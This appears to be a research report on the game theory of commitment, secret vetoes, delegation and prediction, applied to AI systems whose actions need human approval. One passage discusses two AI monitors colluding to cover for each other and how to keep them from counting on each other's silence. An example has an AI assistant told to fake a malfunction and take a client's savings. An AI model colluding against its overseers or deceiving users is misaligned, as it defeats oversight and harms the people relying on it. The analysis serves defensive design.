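The terms in ab cancel. If the owner secretly tells its approver to refuse, a falls to 0, b stays the same because the counterpart hasn't noticed, and the payoff rises to 3b. Secretly refusing therefore raises the owner's payoff for every value of b, as long as the approver would otherwise have consented at least sometimes. This also covers owners who randomize, whom the theorem leaves out, because any chance of consenting lowers the owner's payoff without raising b.

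Now change one thing. Under joint execution, neither side's action takes effect until both sides have approved, so a refusal by either approver leaves both sides defecting. In Tennenholtz's disk-space example, neither disk would open until both programmers had signed. Each owner gets 2 if both approvers consent and 0 otherwise, which makes the average payoff

2 × ab + 0 × (1 − ab) = 2ab.

This payoff rises with a. An owner who secretly orders a refusal brings it down to 0, so the owner never gains by doing this. At best, if the other approver was going to refuse anyway, the owner loses nothing.

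The next table shows both arrangements with approvers who consent 90% of the time unless their owner tells them to refuse.

| | Each action stands alone | Joint execution |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner interferes | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| The first owner secretly orders a refusal | 2.7 | 0 |
| The other owner secretly orders a refusal | −0.9 | 0 |
| Both owners order a refusal | 0 | 0 |

Joint execution does slightly worse than separate actions in the top row. When only one side cooperates, that side loses 1 and the other gains 3, and joint execution forgoes that net gain. With approval rates of 60% the difference is larger, 0.72 against 1.2. But comparing the arrangements at equal approval rates makes separate actions look better than they are, because under separate actions each owner wants its own approver's rate to be as low as possible, while under joint execution each wants it to be as high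 as possible.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because joint execution changes the original game into one where each player consents or refuses, and each gets 2 only if both consent. Mutual consent is a Nash equilibrium of that game, so the theorem allows it even if both owners can secretly change their approvers' instructions. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, since consenting alone achieves nothing, but an owner risks nothing by consenting.

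The counterpart knows equally little about the approver in both arrangements, and the approver may be just as free to refuse. The effect of her refusal therefore matters as much as whether anyone can foresee it, but someone still has to build a mechanism that actually holds both actions back.

### Hired agents with open and secret contracts

Economists reached a similar conclusion about people decades earlier. A player in a game can hire an agent to play for it, under a contract that rewards the agent for doing something the player would not. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) traces the idea back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1960. A manager whose bonus depends on sales will compete harder for customers than the shareholders would, and a rival who knows about the bonus may back off.

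Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, assumed that the contracts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. They showed that every Pareto optimal outcome (one where no player could do better without another doing worse) can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with agents. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no player relies on a threat it would not carry out. They illustrated this with a market in which two firms each choose how much to produce.

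Open contracts do not guarantee a good result, however. In *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, Polo and Tedeschi show that the result depends on the kinds of contract available. Suppose two identical firms sell in a market where the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 60 minus their total output. If the owners run the firms themselves, each firm produces 20 units and earns 400. Suppose instead that each owner hires a manager, paid according to a weighted mix of revenue and cost, and the rival can see the contract. By Polo and Tedeschi's formula, each firm then produces 24 units and earns only 288 before paying its manager. Each would earn 450 if both produced 15. Contracts that also depend on the rival firm's profit can sustain that outcome, along with any other that gives each owner at least what that owner could secure alone.

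Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that a contract the rival cannot see cannot serve as a commitment, as far as Nash equilibrium outcomes are concerned, if two conditions hold. It must be common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the owner and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Koçkesen and Ok note that, as a result, delegating in secret does not change the predicted outcome of a game with a single Nash equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

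The reasoning is close to the proof by Duclaux and colleagues. A rival cannot react to a contract it cannot see, so the owner writes the contract as though the rival's action were fixed. Polo and Tedeschi describe an even closer parallel to the secret veto. In their case, the owner announces a contract publicly and then renegotiates it with the agent in private. The public contract corresponds to the program's code, and the private one to what the approver is told privately. The rival does not react to the private contract either, so the owner can treat the rival's action as fixed when deciding what to change.

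*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations where secret delegation still helps a player, even though the player could have played the game without an agent. Whether it helps depends on whether the player steers the agent by incentives or by instructions, whether the game may repeat, and how likely the rival is to observe the arrangement after all.

Koçkesen and Ok give an example in which one player proposes how to split $6 and the other accepts or refuses. The proposer can offer $1 or $5, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A responder who plays for himself will accept $1, since it beats nothing, so the proposer offers $1. But suppose the responder first hires an agent to play for him, under a contract that pays her only if she rejects $1 or accepts $5. A proposer who can see the contract will offer $5.

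If the proposer can see only that the responder hired an agent, both outcomes are possible. She offers $5 if she thinks the chance of a tough contract is at least four in five, because a low offer would then bring her $5 at most one time in five, while the $5 offer brings her $1 for certain. Koçkesen and Ok argue that she ought to expect a tough contract, because the responder would have no reason to pay an agent to accept an offer he could have accepted himself.

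This works because the agent never has to carry out the threat. If the proposer believes it, she makes the high offer and the agent accepts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the agent has to cooperate, which lowers the payoff by 1, so the owner gains by secretly cancelling the order. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to sequential games in which both players can hire agents. Its main result is that secret contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives both players more than they could secure alone. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so this result does not help two approved systems cooperate there.

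Even the threat to refuse a low offer is fragile if the responder and his agent can renegotiate their contract after the offer arrives. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, point out that both would then gain by dropping the tough contract and taking the money. They found that the threat can survive if the responder cannot see the offer. An agent who asks for a new contract may be holding a generous offer and trying to keep more of it for herself, so the responder refuses to renegotiate. But they also give a similar-looking coordination game in which the same lack of information does not preserve the commitment.

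### Approvers whom the owner cannot redirect

One objection is that an owner cannot always control an approver. A compliance officer who has signed every contract that met the rules for ten years may well ignore a private request to sabotage the next one, and so may a professional who could lose her licence for agreeing to it.

The objection is that, contrary to one premise of the theorem, no lookalike system exists that takes the desired action. It does not depend on whether such a system would fool the counterpart. If every approver the owner could appoint would sign a conforming deal whatever the owner told her, the owner has no such system to switch to, and the proof does not apply.

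Gilson and Mnookin made a version of this argument about lawyers in *Disputing Through Agents*. They suggested that clients who do not trust each other may be able to commit to cooperating by choosing lawyers with a reputation for it. This differs from the usual view, described in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, that lawyers make disputes longer and more bitter at their clients' expense.

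This seems right but incomplete, because the owner also chooses the approver. If a dutiful approver and a pliable one look the same from outside, the owner can appoint the pliable one, and the lookalike system exists after all. So the counterpart must be able to tell the two approvers apart, as the lawyers in the divorce example by Kalai and colleagues know each other's types. Those lawyers cannot tell which unrepresented spouses mean to cooperate, so even the flexible lawyers trust none of those spouses.

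The owner might also appoint a respected approver but secretly make the decisions itself. *Lying about Delegation* describes an experiment in which one player had a sum to share with another and could hand the decision to a third person. The recipient could veto the result but could not check who had made the decision, so the first player could make it and claim to have delegated it.

A long record is weaker evidence than it looks. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if an opponent sees only how an AI system behaves on a set of test inputs, the owner can change its behavior on every other input without detection. Tests deter this only if the system can't distinguish the real case from a test. Similarly, an approver who has signed routine deals for ten years could still refuse an unusually large one, if both she and the owner can see that it is unusual.

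A stake of her own would make an approver hard to redirect. Katz assumed in his negative result that owner and agent have the same preferences, but he thought that his conditions would typically not hold. When they fail, contract terms that the owner chose for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, may commit the agent as a side effect.

Polo and Tedeschi show that even a small obstacle to secret payments can be enough to preserve a commitment. Suppose the approver's public contract makes her pay the owner a fine if she refuses a conforming deal. By itself the fine changes nothing, because the owner can privately promise to refund it and still gain 1 from her refusal. But suppose secret payments are wasteful, and the owner must spend $105 to get $100 to her unnoticed. Refunding the fine then costs the owner 5% of it, and with a fine above 20, that loss exceeds the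 owner's gain from the refusal. They show more generally that commitments survive renegotiation if the waste increases with the size of the secret payment, however small the waste is, because the owners can always write a public contract with a penalty steep enough to make up for it.

None of these protections applies when the approver is the owner, as when a person confirms her own shopping agent's purchases. She has nobody to bribe or instruct, and a fine payable to herself would not deter her. She can refuse, so a counterpart can rely on her consent only if refusing would leave her no better off.

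## How much a counterpart must know for cooperation to hold

A counterpart usually knows something about an approver, such as which firm employs her, what policy she has published, or how she decided last month. Undetectable deviations are therefore an extreme case. More often, a change of plan leaves some trace that the counterpart might notice. Cooperation should then start to hold at some level of knowledge between none and complete.

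### Eight programs with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues looked for this point with their library of eight programs, but this time hid the code. Like the uncertain version of DUPOC, each program received a list of possible opponents with their probabilities. The actual opponent and programs similar to it got the highest probabilities. One setting controlled how steeply the probabilities fell for less similar programs, so the list could range from useless, with all eight equally likely, to identifying the opponent with certainty.

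For behavioral signals, resemblance was measured by counting the opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. For syntactic signals, it was measured by counting the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

In these experiments, transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. If the opponent is equally likely to be any of eight programs, there are three bits of uncertainty, which three yes-or-no questions can resolve. A transparency of 0.48 leaves about 1.56 bits, roughly the same as for three equally likely programs.

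A program cooperated if the total probability of the candidates it would cooperate with was at least a caution level that was the same for every program.

When caution was 0.8 and signals were behavioral, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation was also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

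| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs that had to be certain before cooperating needed to identify their opponent exactly. Those with a caution of 0.5 needed to know very little about their opponent, and with syntactic signals they could cooperate while 93% of the uncertainty remained.

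Syntactic signals supported cooperation at lower transparency than behavioral signals when caution was 0.7 or less, and the reverse was true at 0.8 and 0.9. At equal transparency, both kinds remove the same amount of uncertainty, but they can distinguish different pairs of programs, so what a counterpart knows matters as well as how much.

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Below the thresholds, the simulated populations ended up defecting, except in three narrow ranges with behavioral signals. In those ranges they kept cycling, and both sides cooperated about a fifth of the time.

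The single thresholds also depend on Duclaux and colleagues' assumption that a program cannot prove, within its length limit, that another program's search fails. Whether it can is an open problem. If it can, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

### From a list of programs to a person

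The jump between 0.47 and 0.48 is probably due largely to the design. There are only eight programs, each following a yes-or-no rule, so a small change in the probabilities has no effect until some total crosses the caution level and a program's action flips. When Duclaux and colleagues averaged over the six caution levels in the table, cooperation rose in steps of one sixth. Real counterparts have many different standards and deal with many approvers, so their cooperation would probably rise more gradually still.

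The programs also have better information than a counterpart has about a person. The true opponent is always on the list, and each program always produces the same signal. Nobody has a complete list of the people an approver might be. Her owner can also shape the evidence about her, for instance by having her sign a run of small deals before a large one. So we can't convert 0.48 into a number of past decisions a counterpart would need to see.

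The result for full caution carries over better. A counterpart that requires certainty, as DUPOC does, will never cooperate with a system whose approver is free to refuse, no matter how much it learns about her. To get any cooperation, it has to accept some risk. The size of that risk depends on whether the owner would gain by exploiting the counterpart.

### A refusal that might leak

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) study players who are partly readable. In their opening example, two large firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain but causes the target a much larger loss, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak even though the board meets in private. A firm that hears of a planned lawsuit will sue as well.

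The board is in nearly the same position as an approver. Let d be the probability that the counterpart detects a planned defection and answers it by defecting. With the payoffs used so far, an owner gets 2 if both sides cooperate. If the owner secretly plans to defect, it gets 3 when the plan stays secret and 0 when it leaks, an average of 3(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good if

2 ≥ 3(1 − d), which means d ≥ 1/3.

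Leaks from a board's discussions can therefore save an agreement that would fail if those discussions stayed private. Halpern and Pass suggest that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

If the leak reveals the refusal only after the counterpart's own action has taken effect, the counterpart cannot respond, so d is 0 for this calculation. The counterpart might still tell others or refuse to deal again, but those responses affect future games, not this one.

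*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) allows for a counterpart that might defect anyway. Let b be the probability that the counterpart cooperates if it notices nothing. This could be below 1 because the counterpart has its own approver. The owner gets 3b − 1 on average by cooperating and 3b(1 − d) by planning to defect, so cooperating is at least as good if 3bd ≥ 1. The table shows how high d must be for this to hold.

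| Chance that the counterpart cooperates if it notices nothing | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 40% | 83% |
| Below 33% | No chance is high enough |

The less likely the counterpart was to cooperate, the less an owner loses when a planned defection leaks. So when both approvers often refuse for honest reasons, deliberate refusals become more tempting too. If nothing can leak, as with secret vetoes, d is 0 and the condition fails for every b.

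### Whether the deal is worth having at all

Suppose the approver consents with probability b, and this rate is a fact about her that nobody is manipulating. The counterpart gains 3 if she consents and loses 1 by cooperating whether or not she does, so cooperating brings it 3b − 1 on average. Mutual defection brings 0, so the deal is better for the counterpart than no deal if b is above 1/3.

Both thresholds are 1/3 because a cooperator gives up 1 and the other side gains 3. If the other side gained 5, both would be 1/5. The first threshold applies to the chance of catching a planned defection, which determines whether the owner is tempted to defect. The second applies to the chance that the approver consents, which determines whether the counterpart gains from the arrangement.

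A system can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose an approver consents nine times in ten and nobody could detect a secret order to refuse. The counterpart would average 1.7 by cooperating, far better than 0. But the owner would gain 0.9 by giving the order, so the approval rate is unlikely to stay at 90%. Now suppose that secret orders always leak, but that the approver honestly rejects four proposals in five for reasons that emerge only at the last minute. The owner has no reason to cheat a counterpart that would otherwise cooperate. The counterpart should still decline, since it would lose 0.4 on average by cooperating.

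Even above 1/3, the counterpart would get more by defecting if its choice had no effect on the approved system, since it would save the cost of 1. Meeting the second threshold means only that mutual cooperation is better for the counterpart than mutual defection. The threshold is also low compared with the caution levels in the simulations. A counterpart that requires 80% confidence gives up some deals that would have benefited it on average, but it is harder to exploit.

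### Can anyone tell who will defect?

The philosopher David Gauthier had already described people as translucent in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A conditional cooperator cooperates with people it recognises as conditional cooperators, and a defector exploits anyone it can. Suppose a share r of the population are conditional cooperators. Two of them recognise each other with probability p, and a defector fools one of them with probability q. With the payoffs used here, a conditional cooperator averages 2rp − (1 − r)q and a defector averages 3rq. Conditional cooperation does better if

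p/q > 1 + 1/(2r).

Conditional cooperators must recognise each other more than twice as often as defectors fool them if they make up half the population, and more than six times as often if they make up only a tenth. The same condition would apply in a market where some approvers reliably follow through and others only look as though they will. A counterpart that meets few reliable approvers needs much better evidence to tell them from the rest.

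The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions make such recognition possible, because signs like blushing are hard to fake. He, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan later had people talk for half an hour before playing one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with each other. The players predicted each other's choices substantially better than chance. This is encouraging for people who meet, but an AI counterpart may never talk to the approver or see her face.

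People also tend to think they are easier to read than they are. In a later version of *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. They use this to explain why many people cooperate in anonymous computer-based experiments, where nobody could notice a change of mind. In their view, people bring habits from everyday life, where others often do notice.

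An approver with this habit would be more dependable than the real chance of detection justifies. She might refuse to follow a secret order because she feels the other side would somehow know. An owner that handles thousands of deals could count how often anyone noticed such orders, and would be less likely to overestimate that chance.

Critch and colleagues object that the results on translucent players assume common knowledge that everyone is rational and would remain so if someone changed plans, which they think may be unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions. The objection applies to the general theory of Halpern and Pass, which rules out an action only if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff from some other action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays 0 at worst and cooperating pays 2 at best, so cooperation is not ruled out. But the 1/3 threshold for detection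 does not depend on that assumption. Capraro and Halpern need only the player's own beliefs about what would happen if it defected, wherever those beliefs come from.

### Evidence that is sometimes wrong

So far the counterpart has either noticed a planned defection or noticed nothing. It can also see false evidence that an honest approver is about to refuse. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise of this kind can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

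*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) illustrates the argument with a simple game. A leader chooses first, as if claiming a larger or smaller share of a market, and a follower responds after seeing a signal of that choice. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader claims more** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
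| **Leader claims less** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the signal is always right, the follower gives way to a leader who claims more and stands firm against one who claims less, so the leader claims more and gets 4.80. If the follower could see nothing, the only equilibrium would be for the leader to claim less and the follower to stand firm. The leader would then get 3.20, so being able to commit visibly is worth 1.60 to the leader.

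Now suppose the signal is wrong one time in a hundred. A follower who is sure that the leader will claim more has to treat any signal to the contrary as an error, so it gives way whatever the signal shows. But then the leader can claim less and get 6.40, because the follower will still give way, so claiming more for certain is no longer part of an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomizing is the one in which the leader gets 3.20, as though the signal did not exist. *The Fragility of Commitment* similarly shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader slightly lowers the follower's payoff, the leader gets the same payoff as if nobody could observe it, although commitment becomes valuable again if players are only boundedly rational.

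Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomize. In the game above, with errors at 1%, there is an equilibrium in which the leader claims more 99% of the time. The follower always gives way after a signal that the leader has claimed more, and 49% of the time after the opposite signal. The follower has reason to heed the signal because the leader sometimes does not claim more, so the opposite signal is as likely to be accurate as to be an error. The leader averages 4.78, almost the full 4.80, and still averages 4.60 with errors at 10%. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects this one.

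The leader may also have private information. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, reconsidered Bagwell's problem for that case. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment*, explain why this matters. In Bagwell's equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it learns nothing from looking. If the follower is at all unsure because the leader's costs or motives are private, it can learn from the signal and may change its response. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think that players in real situations are almost always at least slightly unsure.

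They also give an example in which the follower sees the leader's choice either perfectly or not at all, and the leader doesn't know which. The leader commits if the follower has at least a three-quarters chance of seeing its choice, and doesn't commit if that chance is below two thirds. Between those values, every equilibrium involves randomizing. So commitment can hold despite a fairly large chance that the follower sees nothing, even if the leader never lapses.

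Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students, with 20 leaders at each of three error rates. Each student played five rounds, each against a new opponent. With errors at 1%, 13 of the 20 leaders claimed more in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With errors at 10%, the number rose from 7 to 14. With no errors, it fell from 15 to 14, perhaps because the students got bored with such a simple game. The 10% error rate discouraged leaders at first, as Bagwell's argument would suggest, but they committed more often with experience.

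Slight noise is less worrying for approved systems than Bagwell's result suggests. His argument requires a counterpart so sure of what the approver will do that it ignores evidence that she will do otherwise, and few counterparts would be that sure about a person who is free to refuse. The counterpart still needs evidence that depends on what she will actually do, and the program's code does not.

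### Programs that cooperate with whatever resembles them

Bagwell's follower can also ignore its signal without the leader noticing. But when two programs observe each other, one that ignored its signal would look different to the other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that such programs can sustain cooperation even if each sees only one number, a noisy measure of how different they are.

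In the main example, each owner chooses a threshold, and the owner's program cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two owners' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so the observed difference is never above 1 and both programs always cooperate.

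Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9, hoping to defect a little more often. The gap is now 0.1. That owner's program cooperates if the error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The other program cooperates if the error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the owner who deviated averages 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, down from 2. If it lowers the threshold to 0.5, its program never cooperates, the other cooperates half the time, and the owner averages 1.5.

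In this example, for each percentage point of cooperation that an owner withholds, the other side's cooperation falls by half a point. That is enough to make withholding unprofitable, because cooperating lowers a side's payoff by 1 and receiving cooperation raises it by 3, so any fall of more than a third of a point leaves the owner worse off. The same calculation applies when an owner considers slightly lowering the approver's approval rate. The counterpart doesn't have to detect the change with certainty, but its cooperation has to fall by at least a third as much.

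The shape of the error's distribution affects cooperation more than the error's size. If the error is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, however large, two owners who both set their thresholds at that maximum still get full cooperation, provided cooperating gives the other side at least twice what the cooperator loses. If the error follows a bell curve and cooperating gives the other side exactly twice what the cooperator loses, both programs cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

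Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a signal with only two values can support every outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other cannot prevent it from getting. The signal only needs to show whether both owners submitted the agreed programs. It can therefore support as much cooperation as access to the full source code.

Learning to use such a signal is harder. When the researchers started with random programs and trained each in turn to respond as well as possible to the other, the programs generally ended up defecting. Programs that were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partly cooperative equilibria.

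Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator might supply the signal, or that the programs might detect that they come from the same code base. For systems with human approvers, the comparison would have to include the approvers. If a mediator compares only the programs, an owner can secretly order an approver to refuse and the reported difference will still be zero. A mediator that also compared the approvers' contracts and recent decisions could report the difference more accurately, as long as a secret order would show up in them.

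### When the cooperation is collusion

When two AI systems are supposed to check each other and cooperation means covering up, the people who rely on the check benefit if the systems' knowledge of each other stays below the threshold for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat transparency as something designers can control by limiting what each system learns about the other.

Hiding the code may not stop two systems from cooperating, because they might still know that they come from the same company or the same base model. In the simulations, removing 7% of the uncertainty was enough for the least cautious programs in the table to cooperate. A human reviewer whom neither system can predict would make it harder for them to count on each other's silence, for the same reason that an approver makes it harder to count on an honest deal.

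## Predicting the odds of approval but not the decision

A counterpart that cannot read an approver can still try to predict her. It might study her past decisions, talk to people who have dealt with her, or run a model fitted to her record, all of which takes time or money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a counterpart free to choose its action afterwards would waste this effort, since defecting would leave it better off whatever it learned. Prediction is useful when the best action depends on what the other side will do, as it does for someone deciding whether to hand over money.

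### Paying to learn the decision

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

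| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bobble gains by defecting whenever Alice trusts the assistant, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and find out whether the assistant will cooperate. This is exact prediction, or "pure-strategy simulation" in the literature. It reveals the action the other side will take, including the result of any chance element.

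In equilibrium, both Alice and Bobble randomize. If Alice always checked, Bobble would always cooperate, but then Alice could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would do better to defect. Suppose Bobble defects with probability d. In thousands of dollars, Alice averages 25(1 − d) − 100d if she trusts blindly. If she predicts first, she walks out whenever she foresees a defection, so she averages 25(1 − d) − 7. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time.

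Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. If it defects, it gets $150,000 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she predicts. Cooperating and defecting therefore pay Bobble the same on average if Alice trusts blindly one time in six and predicts the other five. Alice then averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

Halving the price of prediction would halve the defection rate to 3.5%, but Alice would still predict five times in six, because how often she predicts depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Above $20,000, prediction would cost her more than the deal was worth. The bad outcome remains possible at any positive price. At $7,000, if Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice's best choice is to walk out without predicting, and Bobble then has no reason to change.

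Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, had already studied a leader who acts first and a follower who must pay to see what the leader did. The results match those for noisy signals. Commitment is worthless if the leader never randomizes, because the follower then has no reason to pay, but it regains its value if the leader randomizes and the price is low. Bobble's 7% likewise gives Alice a reason to keep paying to look, because she sometimes finds a defection.

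Kovařík and colleagues prove that exact prediction, if it takes few resources, can help both sides in every game where distrust of the predicted player is the only obstacle. These are games in which both sides would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the predicted player could visibly bind itself to one action. Games with certain ties in their payoffs are an exception.

The proof assumes that the prediction is perfectly reliable and covers every part of the other agent. It also assumes that the owner doesn't swap the code after sharing it and that the agent can't tell the sandbox from reality. The prediction can't cover every part of a system with a human approver, because no sandbox can run the approver.

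### Learning only the odds

A counterpart may know that an approver signs nine proposals out of ten without knowing whether she will sign the next one. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study this kind of knowledge in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* and call it mixed-strategy simulation. This report uses the term odds prediction because the method reveals only the probabilities of the other side's actions.

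Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the difference. Suppose a robot uses a random number generator to choose each move with probability one third. Exact prediction reveals its next move and lets the opponent win every round, while odds prediction reveals only that the three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help. Now suppose the robot's owner instead picks at random among three robots, one of which always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Odds prediction is then as good as exact prediction, because the chosen robot's move no longer depends on chance. Similarly, odds prediction would reveal the decision of an approver who always refuses, even if she had been chosen at random.

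In their trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a $40,000 profit. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn the probability that the robot will cooperate.

Suppose the robot always proposes to repay Alice with her share of the profit, but a human approver has to release the payment. If the approver refuses, Bob keeps Alice's money. The probability of cooperation is then the approval rate, p. Suppose Bob can set this rate by choosing the approver or telling her how strict to be. If Alice trusts the robot, she averages 20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100, and Bob averages 100 − 80p. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars.

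| Approval rate | Alice, trusting without prediction | Alice, trusting after paying for prediction | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

If Bob starts with an approver who always consents, he will be tempted to replace her with one who consents 99% of the time, since Alice would be unlikely to withdraw over a 1% risk. He will be tempted in the same way to keep lowering the rate until it reaches 85%, the lowest rate at which Alice does not lose by making the prediction.

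But when Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already spent the $2,000 and cannot get it back. She will therefore accept any approval rate above 100/120, or 83.3%, so Bob lowers the rate to that level. Alice would then lose $2,000 by predicting, so she doesn't predict. If she trusts the robot without predicting, Bob does best with an approver who refuses every payment. So Alice walks out, and both get nothing. The same happens at any positive price for the prediction.

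Exact prediction avoids this because Alice would foresee each refusal and walk out only in those cases. Bob could then gain nothing from a lower approval rate when she was looking. By the same calculation as for Bobble, exact prediction at $2,000 would give Alice an average of $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

A deal that depends on a human approver can therefore fail even when evidence about the approver is available. Here Alice can pay to learn the approval rate exactly, and if she looks, she will see any change Bob has made to it. The deal still fails because Bob sets the rate at a level where trusting him gains her nothing. The exact-copy program avoids this weakness because it rejects any change, whereas Alice accepts any change that leaves her even slightly better off than walking out.

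### A better alternative than walking out

Alice does better if she can also partially trust the robot. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that she might secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. She and Bob would then gain only 10 each if the robot cooperated, but it could take only 25 from her if it defected. The robot cannot tell whether she trusts it fully or partially.

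Bob would like full trust, since it brings him more. Alice prefers it to partial trust as long as

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 10p − 25(1 − p), which means 10p ≥ 75(1 − p).

The approval rate must therefore be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob sets it any lower, Alice switches to partial trust after predicting, and his average falls from about 29 to 12. At 88.2%, she averages 5.9 with either kind of trust, which is enough to pay for a $2,000 prediction.

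Alice and Bob still randomize in equilibrium. By the paper's formulas, Bob uses the 88.2% approver 92% of the time and an approver who refuses everything the other 8%. Alice pays for a prediction 31% of the time, learns from it which approver Bob chose, and then either trusts fully or walks out. Otherwise she trusts partially without buying a prediction. Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Both do worse than with exact prediction at the same price, but much better than nothing. The gain disappears if prediction costs more than about $4,800.

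A smaller commitment would not help if it kept the same ratio of risk to gain. Under full trust, Alice risks 100 to gain 20, or 5 for every 1 she might gain. Under partial trust, she risks only 2.5 for every 1. If she instead lent half as much on the same terms as full trust, she would risk 50 to gain 10, and both loans would stop being worthwhile below the same approval rate, 83.3%. Bob could then reduce her gain to nothing as before. A partly secured loan might help. Kovařík and colleagues prove the result for games with many levels of trust, provided that full trust is valuable enough to the predicted side.

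Odds prediction can also help when the two sides have to agree on a venture as well as trust each other. In one of the paper's examples, there are two possible ventures, and each side gets 1 by staying out of both. If Alice and Bob choose the same venture, Alice can secure 9 in one or 10 in the other even if she refuses to trust Bob. Bob can lower his cooperation rate until trusting him is worth no more to her than refusing. But 9 or 10 is far better than 1, so she still has a good reason to find out which venture he has chosen.

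### An approver who decides last

Partial trust helped because the robot could not see how much Alice trusted it. Suppose instead that the robot can see this, and that Bob can set a different approval rate for each level of trust. He has the approver refuse every payment when Alice trusts partially and release 83.3% of payments when she trusts fully. Partial trust now loses her 25, so her best options are full trust and walking out, each worth nothing to her. She has no reason to pay for a prediction, and the deal fails again.

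Kovařík and colleagues prove in general that predicting only the odds creates no equilibrium that is better for both sides than the existing ones if the predicted side sees the other's action before choosing its own. The theorem assumes that the predicted side never gives a reply when another reply to the same action would be better for both.

Under that assumption, the predicted side can gain more from a given action by the predictor only by leaving the predictor with less. The predicted side can choose the action it wants the predictor to take and respond to all others as harshly as possible, which makes the chosen action attractive by comparison. It can then lower the predictor's payoff from that action until it is no more than the predictor could have guaranteed itself, leaving nothing to make up for the resources used in prediction.

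The theorem also covers the simple trust game, even if Alice and the robot choose at the same time. The robot's action matters only if Alice trusts it, so seeing her choice first would give it no useful information.

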